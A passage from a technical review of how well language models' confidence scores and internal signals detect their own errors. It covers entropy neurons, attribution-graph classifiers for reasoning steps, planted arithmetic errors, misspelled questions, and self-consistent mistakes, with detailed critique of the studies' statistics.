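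The evidence on ranking is much thinner. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with a version that had further RLHF. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the score appears to come from 16 sampled replies per question rather than from the probability of an answer token. Each task had 200 questions. If half the answers were wrong, the AUROC for one task would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the drop could be partly noise.

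*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues the opposite, that RLHF narrows the range of token entropy but preserves the order. It reports a calibration error of 0.182, which Platt scaling cut to 0.021, and an AUROC of 0.599. These figures describe a model after alignment, so they show that its ranking is weak but not whether the ranking was better before alignment.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks the confidence that models state in words as they train on maths problems. Standard reinforcement learning improved calibration but lowered the AUROC. The models used few distinct confidence values, which may have created ties. A round of supervised training that widened the range of values improved both measures. Answer probabilities may behave differently.

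Max-softmax confidence ranked errors well in some of the chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested, so post-training doesn't generally destroy the ranking. To measure how much post-training weakens it, researchers would have to compare max-softmax confidence on the same questions before and after each stage of training. They would also have to separate questions that both versions get wrong from those where the answer changed, because post-training changes which answers are errors as well as how confident the model is in them.

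### Entropy neurons

The sharpness of a model's output also depends on units that barely affect which token ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these "entropy neurons", which sit in the last MLP layer. Like any neuron in that layer, each one adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. LayerNorm then divides the result by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits.

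An entropy neuron writes in directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero, so it adds almost nothing to any logit directly. But it makes the residual stream longer, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. If the useful part of the stream has length 1 and the neuron adds a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it, the total length is $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$, and every logit shrinks by a factor of 1.25. Logits of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. The first option still ranks first, but its confidence falls from 0.74 to 0.65, as if the temperature had gone up.

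Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. The final matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in the model's residual stream to almost zero, and the six neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

To test whether the effect works through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in five model families, in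 models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 Medium, where removing the three strongest entropy neurons changed the entropy far more than the loss.

The neurons seem to work as a hedge against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small reads a passage of 100 tokens twice, it can predict the second copy with high confidence. Holding one entropy neuron at its earlier average during the second copy cut the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong. Copying is part of what activates the neuron, since disabling three induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and continue it)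 sharply reduced its activation.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) finds the same link in question answering from a given text. Removing 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. A model that correctly copies a name from a document may therefore look less certain because it is copying. This makes it harder to treat a sharp distribution as a sign of knowledge and a flat one as a sign of ignorance. Two questions can have the same logits before the neurons rescale them but different confidences afterward. The ranking improves if the neurons are more active on likely errors, and gets worse if they respond to something unrelated, such as repeated text.

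Entropy neurons mainly change how sharp the output distribution is, but they can also affect which token the model chooses. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) removed these neurons in cases where a document contradicted what the model had learned in training. Some predictions switched towards the document, and scores for these switches ranged from 2% to 6.2% across four models. Dividing all logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so the neurons must also act in some other way.

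Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-training makes models more confident. Du (2025) ruled them out in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* after finding them largely unchanged between base and post-trained models. But changes in earlier layers could still make these neurons more or less active, even if their weights stay the same.

The normalised score stays the same when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number, so it removes nearly all of the rescaling by entropy neurons, including any that helps detect wrong answers. If an internal signal beats max-softmax confidence but not the normalised score computed over the whole vocabulary, its advantage may come from undoing a change in the scale of the logits.

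## Reasoning steps: attribution graphs against max-softmax confidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect wrong steps in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Max-softmax confidence ranked the steps only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.62. A classifier trained on a map of the model's internal computation reached 0.70 to 0.92. Its lead of 0.31 on arithmetic is larger than any that Gnosis had over logit entropy, but the classifier and the confidence score also use different tokens, and only the classifier learned from labels.

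### The steps and their labels

The model attempted three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school maths word problems from the standard GSM8K set. The Boolean and arithmetic expressions had 3 to 10 operators.

Zhao and colleagues labelled the Boolean and arithmetic steps in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged each step. They also asked the smaller model to write out the remaining expression after each step, and a program checked whether the expression's value had changed. After "3 + 5 = 8", for example, (3 + 5) × 2 should become 8 × 2. They kept only the steps on which both checks agreed, and dropped everything after the first wrong step because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

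This filtering seems to have removed most of the errors. The model got about 23% of the 40,000 arithmetic expressions wrong (over 9,000), but the arithmetic dataset contains only about 1,900 wrong steps. For Boolean expressions, the model gave almost 3,900 wrong answers, but the dataset contains only about 250 wrong steps. The study therefore tests detectors on errors clear enough for both checks to catch, and these may be easier or harder to detect than the rest.

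The step labels for GSM8K came from the judge model alone. Four of the researchers checked about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps by hand and agreed with the judge 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.26. Most disagreements were about steps after a first error, which the final datasets leave out, but the published agreement figures don't cover GSM8K.

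The GSM8K totals suggest that many of those labels are doubtful. About 577 of the 8,737 steps are labelled wrong. If the solutions stop at the first wrong step, each of these belongs to a different problem. But the model's final answer was wrong on only about 319 of the 1,319 test problems, so at least 258 of the "wrong" steps, or 45%, come from solutions that ended correctly. Some may be real slips that didn't affect the answer, and others are probably correct steps that the judge mislabelled. Random labelling mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, while systematic ones can favour a trained detector, which may learn what the judge tends to reject.

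### Transcoders and attribution graphs

MLP layers are hard to follow because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, while a meaningful pattern spreads over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a substitute called a transcoder. It is a much wider layer that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of its units active at a time:

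$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP, $z$ lists the activations of the units, called features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

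$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP, and the second keeps most features at zero. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Harshavardhan used, reconstructs its input and so describes a state of the model, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small that responds to the endings of European surnames, mainly Polish ones such as "-kowski".

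With transcoders in place, the influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate. At the same token, feature $i$ in an earlier layer adds

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer. If $z_i$ is 2 and the product of the two vectors is 0.5, it adds 1. That product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text, and only $z_i$ changes. Attention heads bring in contributions from earlier tokens, which one calculates in a similar way and multiplies by the attention weight. The method starts from the model's output, finds the features that contributed most to it, then finds what contributed most to those features, and continues back to the input tokens. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs and whose edges are the contributions between them.

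Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers. Each has 131,072 features, and they kept only the 128 most active ones at each token instead of using the penalty. They then built one graph for every reasoning step, at the step's last token, and removed the parts with little influence on the output. From each graph they computed three groups of numbers:

- global statistics, such as the number of features in the graph, the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output
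- node statistics, such as the average activation and how many active features each layer has
- topological statistics, such as how densely the nodes connect and the shortest path from an input token to the output

The researchers trained a boosted-tree classifier to predict from these numbers whether a step was wrong. This kind of classifier is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. For the Boolean and arithmetic steps, they trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

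### The scores

Zhao and colleagues compared the graph classifier with output-side scores and with other internal signals. One of these, from *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024), needs no training and measures how far the hidden state moves and turns from layer to layer. The two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, use the hidden states averaged over the step and learn from labelled steps. These are the AUROCs:

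| Score | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax confidence | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Entropy | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| Energy | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (the better version on arithmetic) | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Neural network probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Graph classifier | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

Wrong steps are rare in all three datasets, so the AUROCs make the classifier look more useful than it would be in practice. The next table gives the AUPR for finding wrong steps, with their share as the chance level:

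| Measure | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUPR, max-softmax confidence | 0.3% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| AUPR, graph classifier | 1.0% | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, max-softmax confidence | 95.2% | 85.0% | 91.9% |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, graph classifier | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. To catch 114 of them, the graph classifier also flags about 3,700 correct steps, compared with 8,400 for max-softmax confidence. That is a large improvement, but only 3% of the steps the graph classifier flags are wrong. On Boolean steps, catching 95% of the errors means flagging about 400 steps for each wrong one.

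The Boolean figures are also the least certain, because the test set has only about 50 wrong steps. With so few, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.04, so max-softmax confidence is about two standard errors above chance. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the boosted trees with a random forest, the AUROC on Boolean steps fell from 0.759 to 0.617. On arithmetic, which has about 370 wrong test steps, the choice of classifier made little difference, with logistic regression, boosted trees and a random forest all scoring between 0.895 and 0.930.

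### Which token the baseline uses

A step has many tokens, and the paper and its published code differ on how the baseline combines them. Zhao and colleagues say in their appendix that the output-side scores use only the logits at the step's last token. The instructions for the published code, Facebook Research's *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, set token aggregation to "average" for these baselines.

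The results fit averaging over several tokens better than using a single one. The study also uses perplexity as a baseline, which for a single token is one divided by the token's probability. If the model always wrote its most likely token, single-token perplexity would rank the steps exactly as max-softmax confidence does, and the AUROCs would match. They differ on all three datasets (0.602 against 0.619 on arithmetic, for example), so either the scores combined several tokens or the model sometimes wrote a token other than its most likely one.

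Both ways of scoring can miss the error. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, then wrote "Multiply 7 by the result: 7 * 14 = 98". The product is right, but the model should have added the other 7 before multiplying. The mistake began at the word "Multiply". By the last token the model only had to complete the product, so its confidence there could be high whether or not multiplying was the right step.

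Averaging over a step's tokens dilutes the probability of the word "Multiply". Suppose a wrong step has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.50. Its average of 0.966 ranks it above a right step with 0.96 at every token. The lowest token probability would easily separate the two steps (0.50 against 0.96), but the study doesn't include that score. The near-chance AUROCs of max-softmax confidence therefore apply to one way of summarising a step, and scoring steps by a better-chosen token might raise them.

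### What explains the lead

Max-softmax confidence does worse than the graph classifier on arithmetic partly because the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Energy uses the same logits but keeps their size, and its AUROC on arithmetic is 0.765. That closes 48% of the gap without internal signals or labels. Energy also closes half the gap on GSM8K, but on Boolean steps it does worse than max-softmax confidence and is close to chance.

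Energy doesn't have this advantage on whole answers. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, max-softmax confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.650 on maths problems across seven models, compared with 0.528 for energy. So logit size doesn't generally indicate correct mathematics. On single arithmetic steps, logit size may partly reflect what kind of token comes next, such as a new line or more digits, if wrong steps tend to end differently from right ones.

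The graph classifier was also trained on labels, which the output-side scores didn't use. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a detector on the output alone, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the labels.

The two probes had both labels and access to the model's hidden states, yet they scored only 0.53 to 0.56, so labels and internal access are not enough by themselves. The low scores may be due to how the probes read the hidden states. On Boolean and GSM8K steps, both probes worked best on layer 0, the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. An average of token embeddings shows roughly which words and numbers a step contains but not their order. The linear probe also had to fit 4,096 weights with only about 200 wrong Boolean steps to learn from, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

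Logistic regression on the graph statistics is the closest match to the linear probe, since both use the same kind of classifier and labels. It scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738, against 0.529, 0.542 and 0.559 for the probe. The graph statistics therefore seem to make information about errors usable by a simple classifier, in Xu and colleagues' sense of "usable".

Two of those numbers, the top token's probability and the output entropy, are output-side signals. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.896 without the global statistics, which include these two, to 0.883 without the node statistics, and to 0.909 without the topological ones. The classifier therefore doesn't depend on being given the confidence directly, but the remaining statistics may still carry traces of it. Each graph starts from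 enough candidate tokens to cover 95% of the output probability, up to ten, so an uncertain prediction produces a graph with more end points. Edge counts and path lengths can then reflect how spread out the distribution is.

The topological statistics matter least, which counts against the idea that the shape of the computation reveals the error. Zhao and colleagues' conference poster shows five graph statistics that differ between right and wrong GSM8K steps. The largest difference is in the total number of active features, where the two averages are 0.855 standard deviations apart. This total may be little more than a count of the tokens. It ranges from about 0.5 million to 2 million, and each token can have at most 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 in all. At that maximum, the range corresponds to about 120 to 490 tokens, a plausible length for a word problem and the solution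 so far.

If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.855 standard deviations would give this one statistic an AUROC of 0.73, slightly above the 0.702 of the whole graph classifier. Text length could predict errors simply because longer problems are often harder and because solutions often open with phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step", which the judge was told to mark as correct. A baseline that used only the number of tokens would have been easy to add and could have shown how much of the GSM8K result depends on length.

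Difficulty is less likely to explain the graph classifier's lead on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test separately for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and the classifier kept its lead each time. The number of operators therefore can't account for the lead, although a step's position in the solution still might.

They also moved the graph to the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question:

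| Position of the graph | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |
| After the step | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

The earlier graph already provides 85% of the improvement over chance on arithmetic, and all of it on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues see a clear advantage for the later position, but the earlier one does better on four of the nine results they report, including AUPR on Boolean steps. The model may have begun planning a wrong step by the earlier position. The classifier may also have learned which situations tend to lead to errors, such as an expression with several brackets left. Ostmeier and colleagues' detector could have done the same when it used only the question. In either case, most of the signal can't come from the model carrying out the faulty step, because it has not yet written that step.

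### Transfer between tasks

If wrong steps had a common signature in the graph, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should work on another. The AUROCs show how far this is true:

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 |
| None (best output-side score) | 0.588 (max-softmax) | 0.765 (energy) |

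Classifiers transfer to some extent between the two kinds of formal expression. The one trained on Boolean steps beats max-softmax confidence on arithmetic (0.696 against 0.619), but it doesn't beat energy. It scores only 0.444 on GSM8K, and the classifier trained on GSM8K scores 0.458 on Boolean steps, about one standard error below chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks have different error signatures. The same pattern would appear if the classifier had learned the circumstances in which errors happen, such as long texts or late steps, because these also vary from task to task.

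### Two repairs

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct two wrong steps. In the first, the model had multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The classifier flagged the step, and they traced the classifier's most important statistic to one very active feature in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the point of the error and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

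In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41 and then wrote "Subtract 41 from −1", which gave −42. Zhao and colleagues strengthened a multiplication feature just before this step, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41.

These interventions are good evidence that multiplication features influence whether the model multiplies, but much weaker evidence that the graph statistics identify the causes of errors. The feature in the first case is in the last layer, so its output passes only through a final normalisation and the final matrix before reaching the logits. Setting it to zero is therefore close to lowering the logit of "Multiply" directly. Preventing the model from writing that word might have had the same effect, since addition was the obvious alternative.

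Zhao and colleagues call their study exploratory and don't report how many flagged steps they tried to repair, so the two successes don't give a success rate. They also don't report the effect of changing a random feature of similar strength, or how often the same change would spoil a step in which multiplying was right. A stronger test would choose features by a rule set in advance, change them in hundreds of right and wrong steps, and count both the repairs and the new errors.

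Even a high repair rate would not show that the model has a separate process for judging its own steps, because both repairs changed the computation that produces the answer. They didn't test whether the classifier's score and the output confidence come from different computations. An attribution graph could in principle reveal such a process, as features that respond to a mistake and lead the model to reconsider. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) looked at a case where one might expect such features, after a reasoning model proposed the answer 70 and then wrote "Wait". The adapters are transcoders that capture what reasoning training changed in the model. In the graph, "Wait" depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. The proposed answer made no meaningful contribution, and none of the adapter features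 appeared to verify it or express uncertainty. This is a single graph, and a check could still take place in parts of the model that the adapters don't cover.

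## Planted and repeated errors: what exactly is being detected

Zhao and colleagues looked for steps that the model had got wrong, and they needed a second model and a checking program to find them. Researchers can avoid this work by planting an error in the text the model reads, since they then know where it is. They can also select one kind of the model's own errors, such as wrong answers that it gives every time. Both designs can produce a very large gap between internal signals and max-softmax confidence. The meaning of that gap depends on the positive class, the cases that a detector has to pick out. With planted errors, the positive class is often flawed inputs rather than wrong answers.

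### Flawed inputs and wrong answers

Suppose half of a model's inputs are clean and half contain a planted error. The model answers a share $a$ of the clean inputs correctly and a share $b$ of the flawed ones. A perfect detector of planted errors gives every clean input one score and every flawed input another. If someone uses it to separate right answers from wrong ones, the earlier formula for the best AUROC gives

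$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2\,(a+b)(2-a-b)}$$

If the planted error lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.10, the AUROC is 0.90. If it lowers accuracy from 0.30 to 0.25, the AUROC is 0.53, even though the detector catches every planted error. Among the flawed inputs alone, the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because the detector gives them all the same score.

### Arithmetic with a wrong earlier step

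Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in arithmetic. A program generated 500 problems of two to four steps and 1,400 worked solutions, or traces. In 900 of the traces, one step has a wrong result, and the later steps continue from it. The wrong result may be off by one, come from the wrong operator, be ten times too large, have the wrong unit, or be 100 − p per cent instead of p per cent.

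For the main test, they gave each model a clean and a flawed version of the same context. The two versions had the same question and the same request for the next step, and differed only in the first step's result. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to tell the versions apart, using activations either from the last token or averaged over all tokens. They compared the probe with six signals computed from the tokens the model then wrote, such as the lowest top-token probability and the average log-probability. The last column below shows how well the same probe predicts failures, meaning problems that the model solves in the clean version but gets wrong in the flawed one.

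| Model | Planted error: probe | Planted error: best output-side signal | Failure: same probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with long reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The output-side signals do badly at finding the planted error, possibly because confidence in the next token can stay high when the model continues correctly from a wrong number. For example, if an earlier step gives 41 instead of 40 and the next step is to add 5, then 46 is as easy to predict as 45 would have been.

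One of the six signals, the highest entropy at any token, scored exactly 0.500 for both Llama models, on both planted errors and failures. A signal that varied would be unlikely to score exactly 0.500 four times, but one with the same value for every trace always does. Real entropies differ from problem to problem, so a constant value probably came from the software, for instance from a failed calculation that returned a default. Goel and colleagues give no reason for the result. If the signal was constant, these four results are not evidence that the models' entropy lacks information about errors.

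The results for Qwen3 with long reasoning are also odd, because all three output-side signals that the paper lists score 0.500 on failures. The signals can't be constant, since they score 0.345, 0.308 and 0.646 on planted errors. The 0.500 here may be a placeholder for an AUROC that the program couldn't compute, and the same may be true of the probe's 0.50 for that model.

### What the probe found in the arithmetic

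The probe also scored exactly 0.500 when it read the last token at layer 0, the token embeddings. The prompts presumably all end in the same token, so its embedding is the same for clean and flawed versions. One layer later, the AUROC was about 0.4 higher because attention had brought in information from earlier tokens.

Averaging the layer-0 embeddings over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.91. The network hasn't processed anything at layer 0, so the average shows only which tokens the prompt contains. Most of the detection is possible from the tokens alone, for example because a result ten times too large has an extra digit. Goel and colleagues' explanation, that later tokens carry traces of the error after the network has processed it, doesn't account for this score.

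Two controls test whether the probe learned more than such cues. In the first, Goel and colleagues put all versions of a problem in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never tested on a problem it had trained on. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003. But the 500 problems come from only 12 templates, so the training set still contained problems built from the same templates as the test problems.

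The second control is more informative. They trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. The average AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.996, depending on the model. Wrong units and tenfold errors transferred perfectly, which is not very surprising, because both often make a number far too large. Off-by-one errors are a harder test, and the probe still scored between 0.916 and 0.992 on them. It must have picked up something more general than the signature of one kind of error, such as a mismatch between an operation and its result. (Goel and colleagues pooled the clean traces across these tests, so some may have appeared in both training and testing, which would make the task easier.)

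The near-chance results on failures follow almost directly from the probe's success. All the traces in that comparison contain a planted error, so an ideal detector would give them all the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. Goel and colleagues mention this possibility. Testing whether the activations contain information about the outcome would require a second probe trained on failures, but they report only the one trained on planted errors.

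The planted errors also explain few of the wrong answers. Qwen3 4B solved 29.1% of the clean problems and 27.9% of the flawed ones. By the formula, a perfect detector of planted errors would therefore have an AUROC of 0.507 for wrong answers. When the probe flagged a step, Goel and colleagues had the model redo it. The share of traces that the probe flagged fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy hardly improved. For Qwen2.5 3B, redoing the step corrected 21 of 65 answers and made 16 others wrong.

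The failure test also seems small. The published accuracies are consistent with 86 problems per condition (25 of 86 is 29.1%, and 24 of 86 is 27.9%), and three conditions of 86 make the 258 traces that the paper reports for each model. If 10 to 20 of 86 flawed traces count as failures, an uninformative score has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.10. The test could easily miss a weak signal in any one model, though it would probably have detected a strong one in at least one of them.

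### Misspelled questions and diffusion models

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, found a similar split in diffusion language models. Such a model starts with an answer made up of blanks. At each step, it computes a probability distribution for every blank and fills in the ones where its top probability is highest. Yadav and colleagues recorded the top probability for each position when the model filled it, and used the geometric mean of these probabilities as the model's confidence in the answer.

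The model LLaDA 8B answered 400 GSM8K word problems, first clean and then with letters swapped. Accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.373, while average confidence barely changed, from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of confidence for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.666 to 0.575.

A probe on the hidden states distinguished misspelled questions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.986. The next table shows how well that probe and other scores detect wrong answers to the misspelled questions. Every score except plain confidence used the same labelled training questions.

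| Score | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.575 |
| Misspelling detector | 0.548 |
| Confidence and misspelling detector together | 0.581 |
| Probe on the question, before any answer | 0.647 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.720 |

Even a perfect misspelling detector would not be much use for finding wrong answers. Accuracy is 0.560 on clean questions and 0.373 on misspelled ones, so the detector's AUROC over both sets together would be 0.59. The table covers only misspelled questions, so there the detector can help only if its score also reflects how much damage the swaps did.

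Yadav and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that a score based only on the question is the same for every possible answer and so can't change how answers rank. That is true of rival answers to one question, but their AUROC compares answers to different questions, where such a score can help a lot. In their own results, the probe that reads only the question scores 0.647, well above confidence, and accounts for half of the answer probe's gain. The misspelling detector fails because typos are a poor guide to which questions the model will get wrong.

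This study treats output-based scores more fairly than most, because it uses labels to train predictors on them too. Yadav and colleagues trained simple predictors on measures including the average and lowest token confidence, the average and highest entropy, and the length of the answer, but none reached 0.59. They didn't report a predictor that combines all of these measures or one that uses the full output distributions, so the output might still contain some of the information that gives the answer probe its lead.

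The AUROC of 0.720 is also the favourable figure, because it comes from a probe trained on clean and misspelled questions together. Training on 200 misspelled questions alone gave 0.665. The gain over confidence on GSM8K averaged 0.073 across four random choices of which letters to swap, but was negative for one of them. With a new probe for each of eleven benchmarks, including GSM8K, the method improved the ranking on five and brought no gain on the other six. The largest loss was 0.070, on WinoGrande. A probe trained on GSM8K still worked on other kinds of typos, such as inserted letters, but added almost nothing on science questions.

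Detecting errors from the model's outputs works much better when the model can answer each question more than once. Agreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.711 with one extra answer per question and 0.842 with ten. The outputs therefore contain a good deal of information about which answers are wrong, but most of it is not in the token probabilities of a single answer.

The confidence may stay high because the model silently repairs the question and then solves the repaired version consistently. Yadav and colleagues asked LLaDA to rewrite the questions it had got wrong in clean form and solve them again. It recovered about three-quarters of the original numbers. Of its second answers, 23% were right and 27% repeated the first mistake. Its average confidence had been 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on right ones. If so, the confidence measures how well the answer fits the model's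 interpretation of the question, so a misreading doesn't lower it.

Swapping characters can also change the numbers in a question, which would make the marked answer wrong. This happened in 54% of the questions, but it doesn't explain the gap, since in the other 46% confidence had an AUROC of 0.550 and the answer probe had 0.732.

The misspellings also lowered the AUROC of confidence in ordinary, non-diffusion models. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.741 to 0.628, and a probe on the model's answers raised it to 0.721. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell by only 0.012. Both ordinary models' confidence still ranked answers better than that of the two diffusion models, but the study included only two models of each kind, so the difference may have little to do with diffusion.

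### Errors that the model repeats

In both of these studies, the internal signal was strong because the input contained something unusual. When a model answers wrongly because of its own false belief, the input has no such feature. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. For example, one model always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a common mistake on websites, when the right answer is magnesium.

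Self-consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. On the trivia set TriviaQA, they rose from 2,300 for Qwen2.5 3B to 4,800 for the 72-billion-parameter version, while other errors fell from about 31,000 to 12,000. The self-consistent share rose from 7% to 29%.

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only the others, and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers in both. Four kinds of detector took part:

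- the average log-probability of the answer's tokens
- the probability of "True" when the model has to say whether its own answer is true
- semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies over ten sampled answers
- a small neural network trained on the model's hidden states, either on the same dataset or on a different one

These are the AUROCs, averaged over four models and two datasets:

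| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.19 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 | 0.42 |
| Hidden-state probe, same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 | 0.10 |
| Hidden-state probe, other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.14 |

The way Tan and colleagues selected the errors guarantees much of the drop for semantic entropy. If every sample means the same, the entropy is zero, so a right answer can at best tie with such an error. If 92% of right answers tie, the AUROC is 0.46. (Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, which is possible because semantic entropy used a fresh set of samples.) The selection also favours errors with high token probabilities, since an answer that appears in all 15 of 15 samples is usually a likely one. The low figures therefore apply to the selected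 errors, and the same detectors do better on a normal mixture of errors.

The hidden-state probes were not used to select the self-consistent errors, so their drop is more interesting. On ordinary errors, a probe may rely partly on the model's uncertainty, which is mostly missing from self-consistent ones. The probe still drops less than token probability does, so its lead grows from 0.155 on other errors to 0.244 on self-consistent ones. However, the probe was trained on labels, which token probability does not use.

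### Asking a second model

The signal that remains in the hidden states need not reflect the model's own uncertainty about its answer. Tan and colleagues also gave the question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.807 to 0.864 when training and testing used the same dataset, and from 0.749 to 0.828 when they used different ones. The second model often helps because it rarely repeats the same errors. Of the errors that Qwen2.5 7B repeated on SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5 14B repeated 28.7% and Llama 3.1 70B repeated 15.9%.

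An earlier version of the paper also shows how each probe did alone. For the answers of Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues report these AUROCs on self-consistent errors:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

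The probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own states scored 0.825. A model less than half its size, with no access to those states, came within 0.012 of that score. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best mixture gave the original model no weight. So any capable model that reads the question and answer can detect most of what the first probe detects, and the gain from a large second model seems to come from its greater knowledge.

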